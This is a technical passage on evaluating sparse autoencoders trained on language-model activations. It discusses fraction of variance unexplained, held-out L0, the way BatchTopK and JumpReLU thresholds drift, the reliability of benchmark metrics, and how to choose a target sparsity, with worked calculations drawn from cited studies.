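This happened when Delisle and Tan whitened the activations before training, which makes the variance more equal across directions. Error outside the dominant direction fell by 39.4%, but total error rose to 2.4 times its previous value, so anyone choosing by total FVU would have rejected whitening.

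Comparisons of total FVU between layers can also be misleading. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction accounts for about 94% of the variance at a middle layer but only 11% at the last. Suppose SAEs at both layers reconstruct the dominant direction perfectly and leave 20% of the remaining variance unexplained. Total FVU would be 0.012 at the middle layer and 0.178 at the last, although both SAEs explain the same share of the variance outside the dominant direction.

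Researchers can largely avoid this problem by rescaling activations or removing those with extreme lengths. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs rescale each token's activation before encoding it. For one of these SAEs, FVU outside the dominant direction is 10.9 times the total FVU when measured on the original activations, but 1.03 times when measured on the rescaled ones. For Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, the median ratio is 98.8, but it falls to about 1.03 after removing the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. Researchers can also report FVU outside the dominant direction separately.

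Even FVU outside the dominant direction can miss large differences between dictionaries. Many sets of latents can add up to the dominant direction equally well, so SAEs trained from different seeds build it from different latents. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by how much removing each one raised the model's prediction loss. Only 6.4% of the top 50 had a latent with a similar direction in another seed's SAE. A penalty on the size of the latents' activations raised this to 94.9%, while FVU outside the dominant direction only changed from 0.1394 to 0.1387.

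In another GPT-2 experiment, starting one latent along the dominant direction raised the sharing of latents between runs from 5.5% to 68%, but worsened the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside that direction from 0.149 to 0.165. Choosing settings by FVU would have ruled out this change. A latent that appears in only one run is a poor candidate for a feature of the model, though a shared latent isn't necessarily correct.

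Reconstruction and the reproducibility of latents can also improve together. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output, sharing in Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 6% to 99.5%. Error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9%.

### Near-perfect reconstruction without the true features

An SAE can reconstruct almost all of its input and still have the wrong dictionary. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) showed this in a preregistered experiment, which defined success before the results were known. The synthetic activations combine 256 features in 64 dimensions. In the basic version, each feature is present in one out of 32 samples, so each sample contains about eight features. In other versions, some features are nested, meaning they appear only with a partner.

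The experiment covers ten combinations of sparsity penalty, degree of nesting and dictionary size. For each combination, Plascencia trained 20 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty from different initial weights. Each SAE received 200,000 updates, each computed on all 262,144 training samples. An SAE succeeded if every true feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means the same direction.

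None of the 200 SAEs succeeded, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect, with an FVU of roughly 0.001 or less given the size of the activations. The median cosine between a true feature and its closest latent ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across the ten combinations. The paper's conclusion that every latent is far from every true feature slightly overstates the failure, because at least one feature had a match in 44 runs. Still, the 215 matches were only 0.42% of the possible number.

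The codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, which was visible in L0 but not in FVU. In the version without nesting, about 123 of the 256 latents were active at once, compared with eight true features. With that many active latents, a dictionary can easily reconstruct 64-dimensional activations even if the latents' directions are wrong.

Choosing the penalty by FVU would probably have made the dictionary worse. FVU measures reconstruction error, which is normally lowest with a weak penalty. Among the five penalties tried with half of the pairs nested, the weakest gave the lowest median cosine, 0.47, and one 30 times as strong gave the highest, 0.73.

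Doubling the number of updates at the best of these penalties raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also trained 3,300 SAEs with ordinary small batches, covering all 165 combinations in the original plan. None recovered every feature, though 1,100 of them could not have, because they had only 128 latents.

The setting is hard, with four features for every dimension and plain L1 SAEs that have no auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. Every run also uses the same random draw of feature directions. Other designs might do better, and the success criterion is strict, since one missing feature counts as a failure. But every combination, including those trained with small batches, matched fewer than 5% of features on average, so a somewhat looser criterion would hardly change the conclusion that an SAE can have a very low FVU and still have a poor dictionary.

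### The case for keeping the most reliable scores

FVU is imperfect, but other measures aren't necessarily better guides. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard collection of quality tests for SAEs, and finds that most of its scores are too noisy to separate similar SAEs. Some of the least noisy scores measure reconstruction, so a rule that excludes them discards some of the most reliable evidence available.

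The most relevant part of the audit compares four variants of the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2b. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct activations with its whole dictionary and with smaller parts of it. The variants differ only in the number of part sizes drawn at each training step, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds on 300 million tokens and scored every run at nine points after a warm-up period, giving 108 values for each of 34 metrics.

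For each metric, the audit splits the variation into differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between points within a run. The key quantity is the share that comes from the variants:

$$\text{share}_{\text{variant}} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{point}}}$$

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics had a share above 0.20.

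| Metric | Variant | Seed | Point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of latents that are alive | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Cosine between activation and reconstruction | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Explained variance | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Mean squared error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL disentangle (changing one attribute without changing others) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
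| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

The first four metrics, which Chanin calls core reconstruction metrics, ranked the variants in the same order for all three seeds. On each of nine other metrics, the best variant was different for every seed. A researcher who trained each variant once and relied on one of those nine would choose largely by luck.

The share of latents that are alive, which is one minus the dead fraction, separated these variants best. It doesn't measure reconstruction, so a rule that excludes reconstruction can still use it. Explained variance and mean squared error are nearly the same measurement on different scales, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Spliced loss, which measures reconstruction through the language model's predictions, had a variant share of only 0.16 and didn't meet the threshold.

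Mean squared error varies little between seeds, so the best of many runs gains little from luck. This weakens part of the case against selecting runs by their score, but comparisons can still be unfair if some methods' settings were searched more thoroughly than others'.

### Precision and validity

Chanin points out that a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. In the Matryoshka comparison, the variant with one part size per step scored better on all four core metrics, while the variant with two scored better on sparse probing with five latents. The variant with two did worse on the core metrics because drawing more part sizes gives the whole dictionary less weight in training. Reconstruction from the whole dictionary then almost inevitably gets worse, even if the latents become more useful.

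The audit also tests metrics on synthetic data, where it can compare an SAE's latents with the true features. Sparse probing with 16 latents had a rank correlation of 0.49 to 0.87 with how closely the latents matched the features, depending on the task. The audit rates the validity of the core metrics as high in a summary table, but reports no such correlation for them.

A rough calculation shows how much precision is worth. Suppose a metric's average score has a correlation of $\rho$ with the quality of the dictionary, and a share $r$ of the variation between single runs comes from real differences between settings. Choosing the best-scoring of $n$ settings then improves quality by an expected

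$$\rho\,\sqrt{r}\; c_n\, \sigma_Q$$

where $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of quality between settings and $c_n$ is the same constant as before. Leaving aside variation within a run, the audit's figures put $r$ close to 1 for mean squared error. For sparse probing with five latents, $r$ is about 0.25/0.34, or 0.74, and its square root is 0.86. Mean squared error is therefore the better guide only if its $\rho$ is at least 0.86 times as large as that of sparse probing.

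These figures are approximate because they come from only 12 training runs, but they suggest that precision can make up for only a small loss of validity. Nobody knows $\rho$ for reconstruction in a real language model. It may well be high when the candidates include badly trained SAEs, since a dictionary that reconstructs very little is unlikely to be useful. It could be much lower among well-trained SAEs with the same L0. In the toy model, when L0 was set too low, the correct dictionary had the worse reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan also cite earlier work in which whitening improved sparse probing but made reconstruction worse.

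Reconstruction scores therefore measure only part of the goal, though they measure it precisely. That is a good reason to look at them, but a weaker reason to use them to choose settings. When a study compares arms on reconstruction, excluding FVU from the choice of settings also protects the comparison from unequal tuning, however well FVU tracks the quality of the dictionary.

### Leaving FVU out of the choice but not out of the paper

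Studies that choose settings without using FVU still report it, because it is the outcome they compare. Other studies can also report FVU without using it to choose settings. Delisle and Tan, for example, tuned the penalties of two SAE designs towards an L0 of 64 and reported FVU outside the dominant direction for one of them.

Once the choice is final, a study can also report the FVU of the settings it didn't choose. Suppose the chosen settings have an FVU of 0.21 in arm A and 0.20 in arm B, while the lowest values among the candidates are 0.18 and 0.195. Readers can then see that the rule chose settings 0.03 above the lowest FVU in A but only 0.005 above it in B, so B's small lead may reflect the choice of settings more than the methods. The study would still need to rerun the lowest-FVU settings with new seeds before claiming that A is better at its best.

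## Held-out L0: is the autoencoder as sparse as intended?

Researchers who ignore reconstruction when choosing settings still have to check that each SAE is as sparse as planned. More active latents usually mean a lower FVU, so two equally good methods will get different scores if one ends up with a higher L0. L0 often changes between training and use, and many training methods miss their target L0.

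### Measuring held-out L0

Held-out L0 is an average over tokens from text the SAE never saw in training. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trains SAEs on 300 million tokens and evaluates them on the next 10 million. A split like this should fall between documents, so that no document is in both parts.

L0 also depends on which tokens are counted. Padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a common length, carries no information, and Delisle and Tan exclude it. Whether to count the first token of a text is less clear, because massive activations often occur there. In Llama models, the latents that build the dominant direction fire almost exclusively at that position. If the first token activates 500 latents and every other token activates 50, L0 for texts of 128 tokens is 53.5 with the first token and 50 without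 it.

Excluding first tokens is reasonable if the study does so in every arm, and in both training and evaluation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards any token whose activation at some layer is more than 20 times the average length. Nearly all of these are the first token in their text. If the arms are different language models, a rule based on activation length could remove different tokens in each, so a rule based on position is safer.

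For BatchTopK, the measurement should use the final thresholds, not selection within each batch.

The estimate also needs a standard error. Tokens from the same document tend to activate similar numbers of latents, so treating them as independent makes the estimate look too precise. With $D$ documents of equal length, a better formula is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_D}{\sqrt{D}}$$

where $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the document averages. Suppose there are 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, with a standard deviation of 30 between tokens and 7 between document averages. Treating tokens as independent gives a standard error of 0.03, but the document formula gives 0.22. When two arms use the same documents, the study can subtract their L0s document by document and apply the formula to the differences. This removes the variation that both arms share. It doesn't cover variation between seeds,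 which requires more training runs.

### Why L0 changes after training

TopK comes closest to its intended L0, but $k is only a maximum. Most versions set negative pre-activations to zero, so a token with fewer than $k$ positive ones uses fewer than $k$ latents. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, report L0s of 63.8 to 63.9 for TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ on GPT-2, but only about 2,970 with $k = 4{,}096$.

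BatchTopK's L0 can change much more when it switches to fixed thresholds. Zhuo and colleagues measured this in a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but reconstructs the output of a language model's feed-forward block from the block's input. In their cross-layer version, a latent can also contribute to the outputs of all later blocks. They trained several designs on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, aiming for a total of 360 active latents per token.

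| Design | L0 | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, choosing within each batch during training | 360 | 26.98% |
| Cross-Layer TopK, the 360 highest-scoring latents across all layers | 360 | 27.07% |
| Per-Layer TopK, 10 latents in each layer | 360 | 27.64% |
| BatchTopK, fixed thresholds on validation data | 289 | 29.04% |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% |

BatchTopK has the lowest FVU during training, but with fixed thresholds its FVU is higher than that of both TopK designs. A study that reported only training L0 and training FVU would have ranked it first.

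Zhuo and colleagues blame the way they estimated the thresholds. For each latent, they took the smallest activation that survived selection in a batch and averaged this value over 1,000 batches, leaving out any in which the latent never fired. Latents tend to fire in bursts, so the average came from the batches in which the latent was most active. This made the thresholds too high, especially for rare latents.

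Thresholds would be too high even without bursts. Suppose a latent's activation is kept whenever it exceeds 1, and the kept activations are spread evenly between 1 and 3. If the latent fires $n$ times in a batch, the smallest of these activations is on average $1 + 2/(n+1)$. Using that value as the threshold removes a fraction $1/(n+1)$ of the latent's activations, which is 1% for a latent that fires 99 times per batch and half for one that fires once. The transcoder had about 1.18 million latents, and each batch had 8,192 tokens with 360 active latents per token. The average latent therefore fired only 2.5 times per batch, so this problem probably affected most of the dictionary.

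The 20% drop in L0 may not be typical of BatchTopK. Bussmann and colleagues base their single global threshold on whole batches, which keep so many entries that the smallest is very close to the true cut-off. Another option is to keep a moving average of the cut-off during training.

The lower L0 explains only part of the increase in FVU. In the same paper, the FVU of Cross-Layer TopK is proportional to $k^{-0.13}$. If BatchTopK follows the same law, training it for 289 latents would give an FVU of about 27.8%, which would account for 0.8 of the 2.1 percentage points. Most of the rest probably comes from removing latents that the decoder was trained to use, although the two FVUs being compared come from training and validation data respectively.

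### Reaching a target

For designs with a sparsity penalty, the simplest method is to train with several values of $\lambda$ and interpolate. If $\lambda = 1$ gives an L0 of 90 and $\lambda = 2$ gives 50, linear interpolation on logarithmic axes gives $\lambda \approx 1.5$ for a target of 64. The next run may miss the target because the relationship isn't always smooth. In the toy model of *Sparse but Wrong*, the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stayed near the correct value, 11, over a wide range of $\lambda$. Interpolation across such a flat stretch is unreliable, and every correction requires another training run.

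A penalty on the distance from the target is meant to avoid this search. Zhuo and colleagues used

$$\frac{2\lambda}{L^*}\,\big(\lVert a\rVert_0 - L^*\big)^2$$

for their JumpReLU transcoder, where $\lVert a\rVert_0$ is the number of active latents and $L^*$ is the target of 360. L0 stopped falling at 452, more than 25% too high. As L0 approaches the target, the pressure from this penalty fades to nothing, while the reconstruction loss still favours more latents. Let $u$ be the reduction in reconstruction loss from one more active latent. Training settles where this benefit equals the slope of the penalty:

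$$u = \frac{4\lambda\,(L_0 - L^*)}{L^*} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad L_0 - L^* = \frac{u\,L^*}{4\lambda}$$

L0 therefore ends above the target whenever an extra latent is useful. Doubling $\lambda$ would cut the excess of 92 latents by roughly half, or slightly less, because extra latents become more valuable as L0 falls. The excess is small when the penalty is strong relative to $u$, which also explains how Rajamanoharan and colleagues could land close to their targets with a similar penalty. But Zhuo and colleagues found that many latents die if L0 falls too quickly, so they could not simply raise $\lambda$. Even at the strength they chose, 41.2% of the latents were dead. They had to tune $\lambda$ over repeated runs, although the penalty was supposed to replace that kind of search.

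The controller in *SynthSAEBench* solves the problem of fading pressure by changing $\lambda$ itself. It multiplies the penalty coefficient by a number $m$, which it updates after every training batch:

1. It smooths the L0 of the current batch, $L_t$, with a moving average, so that one unusual batch has little effect:
$$\bar{L}_t = 0.99\,\bar{L}_{t-1} + 0.01\,L_t$$
2. It estimates how fast L0 is changing:
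$$r_t = 0.95\,r_{t-1} + 0.05\,(\bar{L}_t - \bar{L}_{t-1})$$
3. It checks whether L0 is already moving towards the target, which is true when $(\bar{L}_t - L^*)\,r_t < 0$. If so, it sets the gain $g$ to 0.01 to avoid overshooting. Otherwise $g = 1$.
4. It calculates the size of the adjustment, which the tanh function keeps below $3 \times 10^{-4}$:
$$\Delta = 3\times 10^{-4}\; g\,\tanh\!\left(10\,\frac{|\bar{L}_t - L^*|}{L^*}\right)$$
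5. It multiplies $m$ by $1 + \Delta$ if L0 is too high and by $1 - \Delta$ if it is too low, keeping $m$ between 0.01 and 100.

Suppose the target is 25 and smoothed L0 is stuck at 30. The relative error is 0.2 and $\tanh(2) = 0.96$, so the penalty grows by about 0.03% per step and doubles in 2,400 steps, out of about 195,000 in a full run. Once L0 starts to fall, the adjustments become 100 times smaller.

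Unlike the quadratic penalty, the controller keeps changing $\lambda$ for as long as L0 differs from the target, so L0 can't settle at the wrong value. But training can end before L0 reaches the target. The learning rate in *SynthSAEBench* falls to zero over the final third of training, so late changes in $\lambda$ have little effect on the SAE. The controller also uses only training batches, so L0 still has to be measured on held-out data.

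An SAE can reach the target L0 by the end of training and still have wrong features if its L0 was too low earlier. *Sparse but Wrong* tested this in the toy model with a true L0 of 11. One SAE started with an L0 of 20 and another with an L0 of 2. Both moved steadily to 11 over 25,000 steps and stayed there for another 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 kept many wrong ones. A controller that temporarily pushes L0 below the target could do similar damage, and the final held-out L0 wouldn't show it. Approaching the target from above is safer. Zhuo and colleagues did this with their TopK designs, lowering the budget from 3,600 latents to 360 over the first quarter of training.

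### How close L0 has to be

How close L0 must be to the target depends on how strongly FVU responds to it. If FVU is proportional to $L_0^{-b}$, a small relative difference $\delta$ in L0 between two arms changes relative FVU by about

$$\frac{\Delta\text{FVU}}{\text{FVU}} \approx b\,\delta$$

The exponent $b$ varies between models and designs. It is 0.13 for the Cross-Layer TopK transcoders. For GPT-2, the tables of Lee and colleagues give normalised errors at three layers:

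| TopK on GPT-2 | $k = 32$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 0.0649 | 0.0513 | 0.0392 |
| Layer 7 | 0.0743 | 0.0587 | 0.0448 |
| Layer 8 | 0.0824 | 0.0653 | 0.0498 |

At all three layers, $b$ is about 0.34 between $k = 32$ and $k = 64$ and about 0.39 between $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, so 0.36 is a fair estimate near $k = 64$.

With this exponent, a 5% difference in L0 changes FVU by about 1.8%. Delisle and Tan report a median FVU of 0.149 outside the dominant direction for GPT-2 with $k = 64$, so a 5% difference in L0 would change it by about 0.0027. This estimate is rough because it applies an exponent from other SAEs to FVU outside the dominant direction.

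Many reported improvements are no larger than the effect of a small mismatch in L0. Removing the dominant direction before training, which helped so much in Qwen-2.5-7B, reduced the remaining error by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models that Delisle and Tan tested. Their comparison avoids this problem because both arms used the same $k$. If the same comparison were run with JumpReLU, a 5% difference in L0 alone could produce an apparent improvement more than twice as large as the smallest of these.

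A study can work backwards from the smallest effect it wants to detect. Let $g$ be that effect as a share of FVU, and let $p$ be the largest part of it that a mismatch may produce. If each arm can miss the target by a relative amount $\tau$, the two arms can differ by as much as $2\tau$. The tolerance is therefore

$$\tau \le \frac{p\,g}{2b}$$

With $p = 1/4$, this gives:

| Smallest effect of interest | Tolerance if $b = 0.13$ | Tolerance if $b = 0.36$ |
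|---|---|---|
| 1% of FVU | 1.0% | 0.35% |
| 2% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 19% | 6.9% |

At an L0 of 64, a tolerance of 0.35% is about 0.22 latents. The standard error in the earlier example is about the same, so 1,000 documents would not be enough to tell whether a single SAE met the tolerance. Using more text or comparing the arms document by document would help.

The same arithmetic can show whether a mismatch could undermine a finding. Elimadi compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on two versions of GPT-2, one with ordinary further training and the other with adversarial training, which exposes the model to deliberately disturbed inputs. With an average of 32 active latents for both models, the error was 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained one. Fixed thresholds gave almost the same gap, 2.5%. To explain that gap, L0 with these thresholds would have to be about 7% higher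 for one model than the other. Measuring it takes little compute and could rule this out.

### Adjusting for a remaining mismatch

If the arms still differ after training, the study can estimate what their FVUs would have been at the target:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{adj}} = \text{FVU}\left(\frac{L_0}{L^*}\right)^{b}$$

Sometimes the adjustment strengthens a result. In the table of transcoders, JumpReLU had the worst FVU despite using the most latents, and adjusting it to 360 latents with $b = 0.13$ raises its FVU from 32.2% to about 33.1%. Adjusting BatchTopK from 289 latents to 360 lowers its FVU from 29.0% to 28.2%, which is still worse than Per-Layer TopK. The FVU ranking therefore doesn't depend on the mismatches in L0.

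The mismatch does matter for another result in that paper. JumpReLU came second of four on the replacement score, which measures how much of the model's computation passes through latents rather than unexplained error. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active latents, which provide more paths for the computation. An adjustment for FVU can't correct that score, so the study would also need a curve of replacement score against L0.

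Small differences are harder to adjust reliably. Delisle and Tan's penalty on the size of latent activations in GPT-2 improved FVU outside the dominant direction by 0.0007. L0 also fell from 64.00 to 63.47, which should have made reconstruction slightly worse. Adjusting for this with $b = 0.36$ raises the improvement to about 0.0011, so more than a third of the adjusted figure depends on an exponent taken from other SAEs.

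The choice of exponent can change which arm has the lower adjusted FVU. Suppose the target L0 is 64, arm A has an L0 of 66 and an FVU of 0.1480, and arm B has an L0 of 63 and an FVU of 0.1495. With $b = 0.36$, the adjusted FVUs are 0.1496 for A and 0.1487 for B, so B is better. With $b = 0.13$, they are 0.1486 and 0.1492, so A is better. Researchers should therefore estimate $b$ from their own SAEs, ideally by training each arm at one L0 slightly below the target and one slightly above. They can then interpolate to the target without relying on an exponent from elsewhere. If they fix the correction method beforehand, they can use FVU from these extra runs to correct the comparison without using it to choose settings.

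### Is the target itself right?

An SAE can hit its target exactly and still have a poor dictionary, because the target may be wrong. When L0 is too low, mixing features together reduces the reconstruction error. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a way to detect this from the directions in the dictionary, without measuring reconstruction. The method calculates the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latents:

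$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} \lvert\cos(d_i, d_j)\rvert$$

For a dictionary of 32,768 latents, this is an average over 537 million pairs.

If the true features are at right angles and each latent matches one feature, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. If two latents both absorb some of a third feature, with components of 0.3 and 0.4, their cosine similarity becomes $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$. The absolute value ensures that negative components count too. In a real model, even unrelated directions overlap slightly. For random directions in 2,000 dimensions, the average absolute cosine similarity is about 0.018, so researchers have to look for a rise above this background.

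To find the right L0, researchers train SAEs at a range of L0s and plot $c_{\text{dec}}$ for each. In the toy model with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and the minimum stayed close to 11 when the 50 features were represented in 40 dimensions. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. A smaller dictionary therefore needs a lower L0. This fits the choice of L0 in *SynthSAEBench*, where 34 features are active on average but 25 seemed a good L0 for most SAEs with a quarter as many latents as features.

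Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, with three seeds at each L0, and compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing on more than 100 tasks. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing was best just before this rise. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. If the result holds more widely, many studies have compared SAEs at a matched L0 where all of them mix features.

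The agreement is only approximate. On Llama, the curve had a clear minimum, but on layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range that included its lowest point. The authors therefore looked for the "elbow" before the sharp rise, which leaves some room for judgement. They consider $c_{\text{dec}}$ better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best one, and they recommend using it together with sparse probing where labels exist.

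A dictionary may not have one right L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents in a Gemma SAE seemed to become purer while others mixed more features. BatchTopK uses a single threshold, so a given L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU can adjust each latent separately, and its lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ on layer 12 of Gemma came at an L0 of about 250 to 300, compared with about 200 for BatchTopK. A study comparing the two designs must either give them the same number of latents or give each its own best L0. Using the same number suits a comparison of reconstruction for a fixed budget. Using each design's best L0 is better for testing which finds better features, but their FVUs are then not directly comparable.

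Finding the right L0 this way requires many training runs, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find it within a single run. Every 100 steps, their method changed L0 slightly, measured the change in $c_{\text{dec}}$ and moved L0 in the direction that reduced $c_{\text{dec}}$. It included a small bias towards lower L0 to cross the flat part of the curve. The method worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in language models, partly because L0 can drop too far before $c_{\text{dec}}$ responds.

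### Letting each activation set its own L0

Lee and colleagues try to avoid choosing $k$. Their top-AFA method relies on the fact that if an activation $x$ is a sum of directions at right angles, its length equals the length of the code $f$. The method adds latents in order of their contribution, largest first, until the length of the code is as close as possible to the length of $x$. For example, if $\lVert x\rVert^2 = 25$ and the largest squared contributions are 16, 9 and 4, the running totals are 16, 25 and 29, so the method keeps two latents. An extra loss, $\lambda_{\text{AFA}}(\lVert f\rVert - \lVert x\rVert)^2$, penalizes any difference between the two lengths.

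Directions in a real dictionary aren't at right angles, which weakens the argument. If no two directions have a cosine similarity above $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, Lee and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{1+\varepsilon(M-1)} \;\le\; \lVert f\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{1-\varepsilon(M-1)}$$

The upper limit is valid only if $\varepsilon(M-1)$ is below 1. With the 12,288 latents used for GPT-2, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.0001. Counting only active latents gives a tighter bound, but even with 64 of them and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\lVert f\rVert^2$ could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.7 times $\lVert x\rVert^2$.

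The method replaces the choice of $k$ with the choice of a weight, $\lambda_{\text{AFA}}$. At layer 6 of GPT-2, changing this weight from 1/16 to 1/128 lowered L0 from 2,344 to 315 and raised the normalised error from 0.0002 to 0.13. An ordinary TopK SAE with $k = 256$ had an error of only 0.026, so it was both sparser and more accurate than the top-AFA SAE with an L0 of 315. With the recommended weight of 1/32, top-AFA reconstructed layer 6 slightly better than any TopK or BatchTopK SAE, but it used about 2,040 latents per token to describe an activation with 768 entries. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on tuning the weight and that they can't yet explain why 1/32 works best. They judged the weights by reconstruction error, so adopting their recommendation would mean choosing settings partly by reconstruction quality.

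## Late-window drift: have sparsity and thresholds settled?

Late-window drift helps show whether an SAE has the right held-out L0 only because training stopped at the right moment. Suppose the target is 64. In one run, L0 reaches 64 halfway through training and stays there. In another, L0 is still falling by one latent every 1,000 steps and reaches 64 only at the last step. Both SAEs have the same held-out L0, but training the second for longer would make it sparser, probably with a higher FVU.

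### Two measures of drift

Let the window cover the last $W$ steps of a run that ends at step $T$. The first measure compares the average held-out L0 of the checkpoints in the first half of the window, $\bar{L}_1$, with the average in the second half, $\bar{L}_2$:

$$\text{drift}_{L_0} = \frac{\lvert \bar{L}_2 - \bar{L}_1\rvert}{\bar{L}_1}$$

If four checkpoints have L0s of 66.0, 65.2, 64.6 and 64.2, the first two average 65.6 and the last two average 64.4, so drift is 1.8%. When L0 changes steadily, the difference between the averages of the two halves is only about half the change over the whole window.

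The second measure is the median relative change in the latents' thresholds:

$$\text{drift}_{\theta} = \operatorname{median}_i\; \frac{\lvert \theta_i(T) - \theta_i(T-W)\rvert}{\theta_i(T-W)}$$

Dead latents can distort the median threshold change. A dead latent rarely has pre-activations near its threshold, so the threshold often stays still. If more than half of the thresholds stay still, the median is zero however much the others move. The calculation should therefore include only latents that fire during the window. Even then, 40% of the thresholds could double without affecting the median, so it helps to report the 90th percentile too.

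L0 can also stay constant while individual latents' firing rates change, because it is the sum of those rates, $L_0 = \sum_i p_i$. Increases in some latents' rates can cancel decreases in others.

For TopK, L0 drift is close to zero by construction and there are no thresholds to track, so neither measure provides much evidence. Some variants need a different measure of sparsity. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), each latent carries part of its value over to later tokens. A BatchTopK budget limits new activations to 20 per token on average, but the decoder reads the accumulated values, and far more of these can be non-zero. Luo and colleagues therefore checked that the number of non-zero accumulated values levelled off during training.

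### What moves thresholds late in training

Gradient noise keeps a JumpReLU threshold moving even after it reaches the point where a borderline activation's benefit equals $\lambda$. Suppose one token in 20,000 has a pre-activation close enough to a latent's threshold to contribute to the threshold's gradient. With 4,096 tokens per batch, only about one batch in five provides any gradient for that threshold, so it moves in occasional jumps. These jumps largely cancel out once the threshold has settled, but before then more of them go in one direction.

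If $\lambda$ is still rising, the settling point rises with it and L0 keeps falling. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs with two recipes. In one, a warm-up schedule for the penalty helped bring L0 down gradually from a high starting value. The other used a constant penalty and started the encoder biases at zero, which kept L0 low throughout. The paper's method needed the second recipe because, when L0 stayed high for long, the latents' directions tended to leave the subspace the activations occupy. This is a possible drawback of approaching the target L0 from above. The warm-up should end well before the measurement window begins, or the measured drift will partly reflect the schedule.

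Activation scale also matters. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found that SAEs trained on raw activations from Gemma-2-2B were stable in shallow layers but increasingly unstable in deeper ones, largely because activation scale varies so much with depth. The paper's initial JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 is effectively ten times lower when activations are ten times larger.

Scale can also change within a run as the encoder's weights grow. If a latent's encoder weights, bias and threshold all grow by 5%, it fires on the same tokens as before. Threshold drift can therefore be high while L0 stays constant.

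Reviving a dead latent disturbs the others because it takes over part of the reconstruction. This can make borderline activations of similar latents less useful and push their thresholds up. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* reinitialised dead latents, a procedure called resampling, every 12,500 steps in runs of up to 450,000 steps. Unless resampling stops early, a window covering the last 10% of a 450,000-step run will contain at least three disturbances.

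### The lag in BatchTopK's threshold

Stevens (2025), in *Training SAEs*, gives code for BatchTopK's moving-average threshold. With a decay of 0.999, the update is

$$\theta_t = 0.999\,\theta_{t-1} + 0.001\,m_t$$

where $m_t$ is the cut-off in batch $t$, the smallest activation that survives selection.

If $m_t$ rises by $s$ per step, the threshold follows at a constant distance $g$. Each step widens the gap by $s$, and the update then closes 0.1% of it, so $0.999\,(g+s) = g$ and $g = 999\,s$. The threshold therefore lags $m_t$ by about as much as $m_t$ rises in 1,000 steps.

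Suppose the cut-off rises steadily from 1.00 at step 40,000 to 1.10 at step 50,000, when training ends. At that rate of 0.00001 per step, the threshold ends 0.01 (0.9%) too low, at 1.09. If lowering the threshold by 1% lets in 2% more activations, L0 in use will be about 65.2 instead of 64. This 1.8% error already exceeds the 1.7% tolerance calculated earlier for detecting an effect of 5% of FVU.

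A falling cut-off has the opposite effect and adds to the loss of active latents that can occur when BatchTopK switches to fixed thresholds. Researchers can remove the lag by freezing the weights after training and averaging the cut-off over many new batches.

The threshold in Stevens's code starts at zero, which is another problem for short runs. With a decay of 0.999 and a constant cut-off, the threshold reaches only 63% of the correct value after 1,000 steps, but more than 99% after 5,000.

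### Telling drift from noise

Suppose the number of active latents has a standard deviation of 30 between tokens. With 100,000 independent tokens, the standard error of L0 is

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{100{,}000}} \approx 0.095$$

The difference between two checkpoints measured on separate samples has a standard error of 0.13, or 0.2% of an L0 of 64. But for 100 documents whose averages have a standard deviation of 7, the document formula gives 0.99, or 1.5%, which is about as large as the drift the study needs to detect.

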